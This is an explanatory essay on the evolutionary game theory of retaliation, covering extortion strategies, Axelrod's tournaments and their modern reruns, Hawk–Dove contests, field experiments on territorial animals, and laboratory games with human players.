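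Mistakes also change the result about stability. Without them, strategies that differ only in situations that never arise earn the same payoff. With them, every sequence of moves happens sometimes, so these differences affect payoffs. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Ordinary tit-for-tat does not meet this condition. After an accidental defection, the victim earns 26.3 by retaliating, which sets off further retaliation, but 30 by forgiving, which restores cooperation. Constant defection and a modified tit-for-tat both meet the condition, so mistakes can stabilise mutual defection as well as cooperation.

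### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that seemed to undermine the case for reciprocity. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the last round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. An extortioner enforces

own payoff − P = χ(opponent's payoff − P),

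with χ greater than 1. If χ = 2, the extortioner always gains twice as much above P as its opponent.

One such strategy cooperates with probability 7/9 after mutual cooperation and 2/3 after it defected and the opponent cooperated. It never cooperates after the opponent has defected. Against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 3.5 per round and its opponent gets 2.25, so their gains above P are 2.5 and 1.25. The opponent can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's payoff twice as fast.

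| Average payoff per round to | against an extortioner | against tit-for-tat | against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

The first column shows why extortion does not last in an evolving population. When two extortioners meet, each would have to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. They therefore earn 1 each, while even an unconditional cooperator among them earns 2.25 and spreads. García and van Veelen describe extortion as a possible catalyst of cooperation but never a stable outcome of evolution. Yandell's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* reports on a study in *Nature Communications* that also found that a selfish strategy of this kind fails as the population evolves.

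A generous strategy enforces the opposite relationship. For instance, its score might fall twice as far short of R as its opponent's does. It scores lower than nearly every opponent except other cooperators, but two generous players earn the full 3 each. A successful strategy meets more and more copies of itself, so this payoff matters more in the long run than its losses to others.

Whether extortion succeeds depends on whether the opponent gives in. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully even though this reduced their own earnings. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the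 opposite result in longer games where people knew they were playing a computer. They learned to cooperate with extortioners about as often as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners ended up with more than R. People may see less point in punishing a program for being unfair.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* divides most well-known strategies into partners and rivals. A partner aims for mutual cooperation and prevents any opponent from earning more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, though it may earn less than its opponent. A rival never earns less than its opponent, even if both do badly as a result. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner, while extortion and constant defection are rivals. Tit-for-tat is both in an endless game without mistakes, but it cannot sustain cooperation when players make mistakes. "Friendly rivals" are designed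 to be both even when mistakes occur.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A strategy's success in a tournament depends on its average score against everyone who enters, so exploiting weak entrants can matter as much as cooperating with strong ones. Axelrod held two such tournaments around 1980. In the first, 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random played each other for 200 rounds per match. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won despite being the simplest entry. Axelrod circulated the results and invited entries for a second tournament. Tit-for-tat won again in a field of 63 strategies, this time without the players knowing how long each match would last.

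Tit-for-tat succeeded without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. It can't defect more often than its opponent, so it either ties or loses by at most T − S, or 5 points. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never defecting first), quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple, and not envious of an opponent's score.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 code for all 63 strategies to run again. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some entries move at random and Axelrod had played each pairing only five times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, with an average score of 2.88. A program by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest, with an average of 2.86. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but can end feuds and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. Axelrod's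 result was therefore the most likely, but another set of random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

The mix of entries also suited tit-for-tat. Players cooperated in 75% of moves, and many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate with it. Its win therefore shows mainly that it does well among cooperators who retaliate.

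Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) had already raised this objection in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, after reanalysing data from the first tournament. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) They concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design of the tournament, the payoffs and the criterion for winning. For example, tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in an individual match, so it would have had no wins in a tournament that counted match victories.

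### Larger and noisier fields

Knight and colleagues tested how much the entry list mattered by adding strategies from a modern library to the original 63. They tried every possible set of one to four newcomers, nearly 79 million in all. Tit-for-tat won about 85% of the time with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. A few extra entries usually did not dislodge it, but larger changes to the list did.

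| Tournament | How tit-for-tat did | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 strategies | Won about 63% of repetitions | Tit-for-tat |
| Original 63, with 1% mistakes | Below 10th | A strategy that cooperated in 61% of moves |
| Original 63 plus entries from an earlier tournament on extortion and generosity | 4th | A generous strategy |
| 272 strategies | Outside the top 16 | A strategy that an evolutionary algorithm had trained |

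The third row is relevant to extortion. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had organised the earlier tournament to test strategies of Press and Dyson's type. In the combined field, the generous version of these strategies came first with a score of 2.83, followed by Borufsen's program, generous tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat. The other strategies of this type were scattered across the ranking.

Most of the top strategies in the field of 272 had been trained against other programs. They cooperated with each other but exploited weaker opponents. Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came 16th. When 5% of moves were mistakes, one of the original entries came third in the same field. Borufsen's program and some other complicated entries from 1980 seem to have been better suited to mistakes and varied opponents than to the tournament they entered.

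These results agree with *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which describes a tournament of 176 strategies in which tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions.

In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight and Marc Harper used data from 45,686 tournaments to look for general rules. Contrary to Axelrod's advice, they found that it helps to be slightly envious and that being clever does no harm. They still recommended not defecting first when there are no mistakes or the game is long, retaliating readily in short matches, and being generous when mistakes are common. They also recommended adapting to how cooperative the other entrants are. Retaliation is therefore part of successful play against almost every set of entrants, but the right amount varies.

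A tournament with a fixed list of entrants also overstates the value of exploiting weak strategies. If losing strategies became rarer, the trained strategies would have fewer weak opponents to exploit. Axelrod simulated this with the entries to his second tournament, giving each strategy a share of the next round in proportion to its success in the last. Tit-for-tat eventually displaced all the others. But no new strategies could appear in the simulation, so it could not show whether tit-for-tat would remain dominant.

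### Populations that keep changing

Before the simulation in which win-stay, lose-shift prevailed, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. Each strategy responded only to the opponent's last move. Near-constant defectors did best at first because they could exploit many gullible cooperators. As these cooperators disappeared, the strategy close to tit-for-tat began to spread, then gave way to generous tit-for-tat. Brembs cites the simulation as showing that strict retaliation can enable cooperation without being the strategy that finally benefits.

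Even generous strategies may not last when new strategies keep appearing. Nowak and Sigmund also studied the 16 strategies that respond to the last round in a fixed way, apart from rare mistakes. More forgiving strategies replaced tit-for-tat, and exploiters replaced those. Constant defectors and permanent retaliators then took over until tit-for-tat returned. When mistakes were more frequent, the cycle stopped and defection prevailed.

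García and van Veelen argue that such cycles are inescapable, however sophisticated the strategies are. Every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has some neutral mutant that can drift in and let a third strategy succeed, a sequence they call an indirect invasion. To check that this happens in practice, they simulated strategies as machines with any number of internal states. Mutations could add a state, delete one, or change the machine's action in one. The populations began with constant defection and moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. In related work, they found that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

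García and van Veelen conclude that no strategy wins for good. Cooperation can still be common, since a population that cycles between cooperation and defection may spend most of its time cooperating. They expected the way new strategies arise to matter more than how sophisticated the strategies are.

Nowak's 2026 simulations support that expectation. One set used the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. The cost was 95% of the benefit, which makes cooperation hard to sustain, and the populations alternated between cooperation and defection. The length of each phase depended on how often players switched to a random strategy. In a population of 1,000 under strong selection, defection was more common than cooperation when fewer than 0.01% of players switched per generation. When between 0.5% and 5% switched, the population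 cooperated nearly all the time.

More frequent mutation shortens periods of defection because it produces the retaliators that can end them. It also shortened periods of cooperation in populations of 100, but in populations of 500 or 1,000 it left them as long as before or lengthened them. Nowak found that cooperation usually ended when retaliators drifted into being too lenient, and that a variety of strategies slowed this drift. This agrees with the calculation above, in which occasional defectors selected against unconditional cooperators before they became too common.

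García and van Veelen's published examples use a mutation rate of one in 10,000, at which retaliators are slow to appear, so the two sets of results are compatible. A large and varied population can remain cooperative even as individual strategies keep replacing each other. These results don't establish how often real populations mutate or experiment at such rates. A 1% rate is very high for a genetic mutation but may be modest for people who copy each other and try new things.

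### Defectors who leave

Both the theorems and the tournaments assume that a defector stays to face retaliation. If it can find a new partner instead, it can collect T again and again from players who don't know its history. Brembs reviews a 1993 model of this by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, in which defectors abandon any partner that stops cooperating. With P = 0, tit-for-tat can keep them out only if partnerships last on average longer than

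τT/(τR + S),

where τ is the average time it takes to find a new partner. With T = 2, R = 1 and S = −1, partnerships must last longer than 2.5 rounds if the search takes five, and longer than 4 if it takes two. If the search takes one round or less, no length of partnership is enough.

Tit-for-tat players can partly protect themselves by watching others and refusing to cooperate with anyone they have seen defect. In a model Brembs describes, this strategy beats ordinary tit-for-tat only when partners are relatively unlikely to meet again and defectors are common. Even then, it reduces the number of roving defectors but does not eliminate them.

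### What carries over to Hawk–Dove contests

Axelrod and Hamilton's condition also applies to repeated Hawk–Dove contests if T = V, R = V/2, P = (V − C)/2 and S = 0. The first fraction becomes V/(V + C), the threshold for deterring constant attackers. The second becomes 1, so tit-for-tat can never deter an opponent that alternates between attacking and retreating. This fraction is 1 even when V exceeds C and the payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma.

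Similarly, the formula for the best probability of forgiving gives one third in the prisoner's dilemma but zero with the Hawk–Dove payoffs. A single round of retaliation takes back only what the attacker gained, so any chance of forgiveness would leave the attacker with a net gain on average.

Mistakes also do more harm in the hawk-dove game. Two tit-for-tat players who make rare mistakes spend a quarter of a long series of meetings fighting, and each averages V/2 − C/8. With V = 2 and C = 4, that is half of what they would earn by sharing, compared with three-quarters in the prisoner's dilemma. If C is more than four times V, their average payoff is negative.

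Free riders exist in both games, but aggressors affect them in opposite ways when V is below C. Defectors remove unconditional cooperators, whereas Hawks help Doves spread, because at δ = 0.9 tit-for-tat earns −9 against a Hawk and a Dove earns 0. Frequent mutation helped to sustain cooperation in Nowak's donation game, but it would not have the same benefit in the Hawk-Dove game if most of the new aggressors were Hawks.

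Tit-for-tat is also harder to establish among Hawks and Doves than among defectors, where it could spread if about 5% of its players' pairings were with each other. In the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves, residents earn a total of 5 at δ = 0.9, while a rare tit-for-tat player earns 0.5. Tit-for-tat players would need 47% of their pairings to be with each other to do better than the residents. Relatives living close together might meet each other this often, but a few scattered retaliators would not.

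Win-stay, lose-shift carries over better than tit-for-tat. After an attack, both players escalate at the next meeting and then return to peace. With V = 2 and C = 4, an attacker gains 1 by taking the whole prize and loses 2 in the fight that follows, so attacking brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation. The threat is also credible at that δ, because yielding would only postpone the fight that restores peace. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, two win-stay, lose-shift players average about 0.96 each over a long series of meetings, compared with 0.5 for tit-for-tat. Doves can't accumulate, because a win-stay, lose-shift player that attacks a Dove by mistake will keep attacking it.

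Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against Hawks. At δ = 0.9, it fights a Hawk at every other meeting and earns −4.7, while the Hawk earns 5.8. A Hawk still cannot invade an established win-stay, lose-shift population, whose members earn 10 from each other. A rare win-stay, lose-shift player cannot invade the mixture of Hawks and Doves either, because it averages 2.6 while the residents average 5.

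## What fighting animals do

Many territorial animals live beside the same neighbours for months and can recognise them individually, so they are good animals to study for signs of retaliation. Once two neighbours have settled a boundary by fighting, they usually respond less aggressively to each other than to strangers. Biologists call this the dear enemy effect, and some have explained it as a form of tit-for-tat.

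The effect alone is weak evidence for retaliation. *Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders* describes explanations that don't require retaliation. Neighbours may already know from earlier fights which of them is stronger. A neighbour is also less of a threat than a stranger without a territory, who may want to take over the resident's entire territory.

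Seeing an owner attack an intruder is also not enough to show that the owner is playing Retaliator. An animal playing Bourgeois would attack however the intruder behaved, and any animal might attack because the intruder looked weak. A better test keeps the owner, the neighbour and the place the same and varies only what the neighbour has recently done.

### Simulated intrusions

Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, ran such a test on small migratory songbirds in a North Carolina forest. She first played a neighbour's song from a loudspeaker just inside the boundary he shared with the subject, and recorded the subject's response. She then simulated two intrusions by playing songs from at least 50 metres inside the territory, close to its centre. In one version these were the neighbour's songs, and in the other a stranger's. At least 45 minutes later she repeated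 the boundary playback. Each male went through both versions, 8 to 10 days apart and with different neighbours.

Ten of the twelve males gave usable results. After the neighbour had apparently intruded, they approached the boundary loudspeaker sooner, came closer and stayed longer. All seven of Godard's measures rose, whereas only three rose after a stranger's intrusion, and by much less, so the males had not simply become more aggressive towards everyone.

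Hyman (2002), in *Conditional strategies in territorial defense*, made a similar comparison with Carolina wrens and found almost the reverse. Owners became more aggressive towards an innocent neighbour after a stranger had intruded, but not towards a neighbour that had apparently intruded itself. Hyman suggested that the wrens' long relationships with their neighbours and the danger from rare strangers might explain this.

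But song sparrows that live beside each other all year do retaliate, so long relationships can't be the whole explanation. Akcay, Wood and colleagues (2009), in *Good neighbour, bad neighbour*, simulated an intrusion by one neighbour, then played the songs of that neighbour and an uninvolved one, each from its own boundary. Males responded more strongly to the intruder's song.

Song sparrows even respond to intrusions on their neighbours' territories. Akçay, Reed and colleagues (2010), in *Indirect reciprocity*, fitted ten males with radio transmitters to track them. While each male was within earshot, they played one neighbour's song inside a second neighbour's territory. Half an hour later, they began playing each neighbour's song from that neighbour's own boundary. Eight of the ten males approached the apparent intruder's boundary, and only three approached the victim's. The difference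 in aggression was 1.20 standard deviations, about the same as the 1.28 in the earlier experiment, which simulated intrusions on the subject's own territory.

In Johnstone's model of eavesdropping, onlookers notice only who won, so fighting back earns no protection. Song sparrows seem to notice more than the outcome. The more vigorously a male had defended his territory against an intruder, the less aggressively the onlooker later responded to him. This is only a correlation among ten birds, but it is relevant to a problem that Akçay and colleagues raised. If onlookers mistook retaliation for aggression and punished it, one intrusion could set off fights throughout the neighbourhood.

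### Forgiving a neighbour

Tit-for-tat also requires an animal to forgive a neighbour that goes back to behaving well. Godard did not test this, although she noticed no extra conflict between the warblers on the following days.

Sogawa and Kohda (2018), in *Tit for Tat in the Dear Enemy Relationship Between Territorial Females*, tested tit for tat in *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika. Pairs of females matched for size lived in adjacent tanks, in sight of each other, for four days. The experimenters then put one female in a transparent case inside the other's tank for five minutes before returning her to her own. The eight resident females attacked a neighbour in the case about as much as they attacked a stranger there. After the neighbour went back to her own tank, the residents' aggression immediately returned to its earlier level, but they spent about 1.5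 times as long near the boundary as before.

This resembles the 1973 Retaliator, which fights back only during the current contest. But a female would behave in nearly the same way if she attacked any fish inside her territory and always tolerated a familiar neighbour outside it. Sogawa and Kohda found that six other females kept attacking a stranger after it moved from the case to the next tank. This shows that females did not tolerate every fish outside their territory, but it doesn't show that their tolerance of neighbours was conditional. The extra time at the boundary is the only sign that a neighbour's earlier intrusion affected a female's later behaviour.

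Sogawa and Kohda suspected that the songbirds, too, were being watchful when they approached a loudspeaker, because they could not see the neighbour they were looking for. They also counted Carolina wrens among the birds that stayed aggressive towards an intruding neighbour, which differs from what Hyman reported.

None of these experiments quite tests the original model. The intruder is a recorded song or a fish in a case, which never uses a dangerous weapon, so the experiments show how owners respond to trespass but not to attack.

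### Why a neighbour might respond this way

An owner may become more aggressive after an intrusion without trying to deter the next one. Godard discussed Ydenberg and colleagues' alternative explanation, in which neighbours compete by how much time and energy each will spend on a dispute. After an intrusion, the owner infers that the neighbour now wants the land more and prepares to spend more too. This explanation predicts the warblers' behaviour as well as tit-for-tat does. Godard thought both could be true, because this reassessment could still have the effect of reciprocity.

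Akcay and colleagues suggested that, for song sparrows, the main danger from an intruding neighbour is that he will father some of the owner's chicks. Guarding against him would then benefit the owner even if it never changed the neighbour's behaviour. To show that retaliation deters intrusion, an experiment would have to show that neighbours intrude less after the owner retaliates. Playback experiments can't test this because the intruder is only a recording played through a loudspeaker.

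It is also uncertain which game the neighbours are playing. Godard argued that it could be a prisoner's dilemma. A male who expanded unopposed might gain a second mate, and the few males she had found with two mates usually had very large territories. A male who tolerated such a neighbour might lose his mate or his territory, which would be worse than constant conflict. But she acknowledged that the boundary might already lie where more land was no longer worth defending. Neighbours would then have no reason to expand, even without the threat of retaliation.

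If Godard's first account is right, retaliation is also the best immediate response to an intrusion, as Akçay and colleagues argued for song sparrows. The songbird experiments therefore do not show that animals will retaliate at a loss, as a Retaliator does against a Hawk when C exceeds V.

### Strength and ownership

In many contests the outcome depends on which animal is stronger. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes experiments in which Jim Marden and Jonathan Waage staged territorial contests between male damselflies with different fat reserves, a good indicator of strength. The weaker male gave way in more than 90% of contests. This figure fell to 86% after Marden added more data.

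In other species, contests last longest between evenly matched animals, which suggests that the contestants compare their strength. Marden at first found no such pattern in the damselflies. A male may know only his own fat reserves, because fat is stored inside the body. In a model based on this idea, each male gives up after spending a fixed proportion, at least half, of his reserves, and the fatter one always wins because he can last longer. Among contests over 500 seconds, the loser's reserves explained 29% of the variation in length and the difference in strength explained 14%. It is unclear from this evidence whether damselflies assess each other, but both accounts explain who wins without retaliation.

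Ownership predicts the outcome of a fight at least as well. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) found reports, in animals from sea urchins to mammals, that the first animal to arrive has an advantage. The reason is harder to establish, because owners are often stronger or have more to lose. Kokko and colleagues found the experiments inconclusive, since many could not separate an animal's willingness to fight from the contest's outcome.

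Kokko and colleagues wrote that cases where intruders always win were absent in nature, but American Scientist describes a possible one, the small Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven from its hiding place may enter another's. The resident then leaves without a fight and looks for a new retreat, sometimes displacing a third spider.

Intruders may well respect owners because owners are willing to fight. But when one animal withdraws before either has escalated, an observer cannot tell whether the owner would attack any intruder or only fight back if attacked.

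### Fights to the death

Some animals fight to the death. Wingless males of certain fig wasps kill each other inside the fig where they hatched, which contains nearly all the females they will ever meet. In 1990, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar attributed such fighting to the loser's poor prospects of reproducing later. An animal that retreats from its only chance to mate may survive, but it will probably leave no offspring.

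This extends the 1973 paper's argument about animals that fight only once. Two later models give similar results for animals that need a territory to breed. In a model published in American Scientist, an animal can fight for an occupied site or keep searching for an empty one, and Hawk is the only stable strategy when few animals survive long enough to find an empty site. Kokko and colleagues found that always fighting can be stable if animals without a territory die young and rarely come across one. They called these animals "desperadoes".

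In their model, deadly fights also limit further violence. They remove competitors and leave territories empty, so an animal that waits has a better chance of finding one. Where this effect is weak, Retaliators could do little to prevent attacks, because an animal with almost no future has little to lose from being injured.

### Punishment in social groups

Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker reviewed retaliation in social animals in *Nature* in 1995. They used "punishment" to mean harming an animal that has harmed the punisher, which makes that animal less likely to repeat the behaviour. The punisher may lose something at first and recover it later because the other animal behaves differently. They described punishment as common and found that animals use it to maintain rank, discourage cheats, discipline offspring and mates, and keep others cooperating.

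This evidence supports retaliation more broadly than the playback experiments do, but most of it concerns dominant animals punishing subordinates. A dominant animal can usually do this at little risk, because the subordinate can seldom punish it back. The Retaliator in the 1973 model faces an opponent as strong as itself. Punishment by dominants therefore fits models in which differences in strength produce a hierarchy at least as well as it fits models in which retaliation keeps the peace between equals.

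### Rage and musth

An animal may drive off opponents by feigning uncontrollable rage, but Maynard Smith and Price did not expect this to work indefinitely. If most animals that seemed furious were really fighting with restraint, selection would favour opponents that partly discounted the display and called the bluff. An animal might then gain by being truly reckless, if it could show this with a sign that others could not fake.

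Maynard Smith and Price suggested the example of a bull elephant in musth, which would be a committed hawk. Musth is a periodic state in which glands on the sides of the head secrete a dark fluid that other elephants can see and smell. Maynard Smith and Price thought that others avoided a bull in musth because of his "madness", and that his higher rank might last for a while afterwards.

Joyce Poole studied African elephants at Amboseli in Kenya and found that bulls in musth were unusually aggressive and had high testosterone. They usually dominated bulls that were not in musth, even larger ones. Two well-matched bulls in musth may fight until one dies, as one would expect of two committed hawks.

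But other bulls can suppress musth. A younger bull may lose the signs of it soon after a stronger bull in musth threatens him. In Pilanesberg, a South African reserve, young orphaned bulls in musth killed more than 40 white rhinoceroses in the 1990s. After managers brought in six older bulls, the young ones spent less time in musth and the killing stopped. Musth therefore seems to be a credible sign that a bull is willing to fight, but it depends on which other bulls are around, so it is a weaker commitment than Maynard Smith and Price had in mind.

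Threats that animals can fake may also persist. American Scientist reports that mantis shrimps defend their cavities by displaying a pair of claw-like limbs. A shrimp that has just moulted cannot fight, yet it threatens more often than others and often drives off much stronger intruders. Intruders can't see whether a resident has moulted, and attacking is dangerous if the resident is strong. In a model of these contests, the weakest and the strongest residents threaten while those in between do not. Threatening makes a resident more vulnerable if the intruder attacks, but the weakest have no other way to keep their homes.

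### Measuring the payoffs

Retaliation is stable only if animals that retaliate leave more offspring than those that don't, and researchers have rarely measured this. Reichert, Crane and colleagues (2021) came fairly close in *No reproductive fitness benefits of dear enemy behaviour in a territorial songbird*. They used repeated playback to imitate a new neighbour settling beside male great tits, then tested the males' response to a stranger. Only some males showed the dear enemy effect. They also monitored nests and tested the chicks' paternity. Males that showed the effect lost no more paternity than the others, but gained no reproductive benefit.

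The result concerns restraint towards a peaceful neighbour and is not direct evidence about retaliation against an aggressive one. The study may also have missed a real benefit, since Reichert and colleagues thought the link between this behaviour and breeding success was indirect and hard to detect. There is better evidence that conflict itself is harmful. In *Experimental evidence that chronic outgroup conflict reduces reproductive success*, researchers repeatedly showed resident groups of a cooperatively breeding fish a neighbour at the edge of their territory for ten minutes at a time.

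Testing the Retaliator's advantage would require comparing the offspring of animals that retaliate with those of animals that yield when both face similar aggressors. The two types are hard to tell apart until something provokes them. Two of the ten song sparrows in the eavesdropping experiment never approached the apparent intruder's boundary, but a single trial cannot show whether they were Doves or would have retaliated on another day.

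## What people do in repeated conflict games

Experimenters can set the payoffs in a game between people, whereas biologists can rarely measure them in an animal contest. Volunteers choose between two moves, usually with neutral labels, and many experiments pay them according to the result. Economists often call the Hawk–Dove game Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the Snowdrift version, a drift blocks two drivers, and each would like the other to shovel but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. Swerving and shovelling are the Dove moves.

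### The mixture of Hawks and Doves

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested whether people settle into the mixture that theory predicts. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. V was 12 and C was 18, so the predicted share of Hawks, V/C, was two-thirds. Everyone also received 3 points regardless of the outcome, so two Hawks got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and when a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 15 and the Dove got 3.

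Each session had 20 two-minute periods, and players could switch moves as often as they liked. In half of the periods, each player faced everyone else at once and earned the average payoff. The computer chose the starting moves at random, so about half the players began as Hawks. The share of Hawks rose to about two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. Earnings fell to about 55% of what a group of Doves would have made. This is good evidence for the theory, because players who chose at random would have played Hawk only half the time.

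In the other periods, the experimenters divided the students into two groups and matched each student only with members of the other group, without telling them. One group became mostly Hawks and the other mostly Doves. By the end of a period, the groups' shares of Hawks differed by about 60 percentage points on average. Fights became rarer and total earnings rose to about 77% of the maximum, but the Hawks got most of the gain.

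This resembles dominance, although neither group was stronger. Chance and history both influenced which group became the Hawks. If the random starting moves clearly favoured the group that ended the previous period as Hawks, it kept that role about 90% of the time. If they clearly favoured the other group, each was about equally likely to end up as the Hawks.

Both groups escalated more than expected in the first 10 to 15 seconds of these periods. Oprea and colleagues suggested that this was a short-lived vendetta. But players had little power to retaliate, since the screen showed only their opponents' average behaviour. In groups of six, one player's switch from Dove to Hawk reduced each opposing Hawk's payoff by only 2.5 points, and it affected aggressive and peaceful opponents alike.

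### How people answer an attack

Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, asked people how they would respond to each move. Their 94 students in Bari, Italy, played once, in pairs, for 20,000 lire, or about €10. Two Doves split the money equally, a Hawk took three-quarters and left a Dove the remaining quarter, and two Hawks got nothing. Subtracting a quarter of the money from every payoff gives the same proportions as in the running example with V = 2 and C = 4.

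The students' answers correspond closely to four of the strategies in the 1973 model:

| Response to a Dove | Response to a Hawk | Share of students | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Dove | 53% | Bully |
| Dove | Dove | 30% | Dove |
| Hawk | Hawk | 6% | Hawk |
| Dove | Hawk | 5% | Retaliator |

Neugebauer and colleagues could not classify the remaining 5%. Retaliators were the rarest of the four types, and 83% of the students would have given way to a Hawk. Given these answers, a player known to have chosen Hawk would have received nearly two-thirds of the money on average, and a player known to have chosen Dove about a third.

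Some students may not have understood the complicated procedure, in which a computer simulated 200 exchanges between each pair to turn their answers into final moves. But a simpler version with 12 pairs gave almost the same result. People may also react more calmly to an imagined attack than to a real one. In a further session, 11 students saw their partner's actual choice before responding, and two of the five who faced a Hawk fought back. Those numbers are too small to show whether a real attack provokes more retaliation.

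People are usually less willing to accept such an unequal split in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Neugebauer and colleagues suggested that fairness costs more in the Hawk–Dove game. A player who answers Dove with Dove instead of Hawk gives up a quarter of the money without increasing the pair's total. People may therefore not expect a partner to be fair, and may resent an aggressive choice less.

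The students played only once, so fighting back cost a quarter of the money without teaching the partner anything. Few of them seem to have followed the Retaliator's rule of fighting back whenever attacked, at least in a game with small stakes.

### When the same pair keeps meeting

Repetition gives people a reason to retaliate, but it does not always make them more peaceful. Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, had 96 students in Lausanne play either Snowdrift or the prisoner's dilemma, with 24 anonymous pairs in each game. Each pair played 12 rounds but believed the game might end after any of them. In Snowdrift, a player got 300 points for defecting on a cooperator, 200 when both cooperated, 100 for cooperating with a defector and 0 when both defected. With 100 subtracted from each payoff, the proportions are again those of V = 2 and C =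 4.

Snowdrift players chose the peaceful move 48% of the time, close to the 50% that theory predicts for a single meeting. This agreement is weaker evidence than Oprea and colleagues' result, since players choosing at random would also have averaged 50%.

A pair earned 400 points between them in any round unless both players escalated, or defected, in which case they earned nothing. Players averaged about 1,742 points each over the 12 rounds, so both must have defected in about 27% of rounds, the same rate one would expect if their choices were unrelated. In the units of the running example, they averaged about 0.45 per round, while sharing, dominance or turn-taking would have given them an average of 1. Some pairs may have settled into one of these arrangements while others fought almost constantly, but repetition did not help the players as a whole.

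The rewards may have contributed to this. Only the four highest scorers in each game won money, so taking risks could improve a player's chance of winning some. Pairs also had little time to reach an understanding, since they played only twelve rounds and had no practice.

Kümmerli and colleagues classified 12 of the 48 Snowdrift players as similar to tit-for-tat, 17 as similar to win-stay, lose-shift and 19 as neither. The first two groups earned about the same, and both earned more than the third. But the classification is weak evidence about retaliation, because it depended only on what players did after defecting against a cooperating partner. Those who usually went back to cooperating counted as tit-for-tat, and those who usually kept defecting counted as win-stay, lose-shift, so a Hawk with a peaceful partner would have been in the second group. The two groups did not differ significantly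 in how they responded to a partner's defection.

*Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Engle-Warnick, 2007) provides better evidence of retaliation. In its version of Chicken, 44 people each played 20 matches, with a random partner in each match and an 80% chance of another round. Each player earned 30 Canadian cents if neither swerved and 90 if both did. If only one swerved, that player earned 60 and the other earned 180.

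In all four sessions, people were more likely to refuse to swerve if their opponent had just refused. The opponent's behaviour in rounds before that had no consistent effect, so there was little sign of permanent retaliation. This pattern resembles tit-for-tat, but some of it may come from turn-taking, since players who take turns also refuse just after their opponent has refused. Taking turns paid an average of 120 cents per round in this game, compared with 90 for always swerving. People refused to swerve more often as the sessions went on, so they did not learn to share with experience.

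Santa-Barbara (1971), in *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, studied how pairs behaved before settling into lasting cooperation or conflict in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In the pairs that reached a high level of cooperation, players retaliated when their partner did not cooperate, but one player also cooperated more than the other, which signalled a willingness to make peace. The pairs that ended in conflict lacked this firmness, signalled cooperation in the wrong way, or both. This is consistent with conditional cooperation working better than aggression or constant yielding. But players chose whether to retaliate, so retaliation may partly have been a feature of pairs that would have cooperated anyway.

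Repeated opportunities to back down can also make a conflict worse. According to the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*, 37% of players refused to back down in a single round of Chicken, but 79% refused in the last round of a four-round game in which the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs kept growing. Selection may explain part of the difference, if only pairs in which nobody had backed down reached the last round.

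### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The 24 pairs that played the prisoner's dilemma in Lausanne cooperated in 29% of their moves, compared with 48% in Snowdrift. Kümmerli and colleagues attributed this to the greater risk of exploitation, since a cooperator who met a defector lost 100 points in the prisoner's dilemma but gained 100 in Snowdrift. They also concluded that repetition had increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Snowdrift. However, they compared their results with theoretical predictions for a single round, which for the prisoner's dilemma is no cooperation, and not with the behavior of people who played only once.

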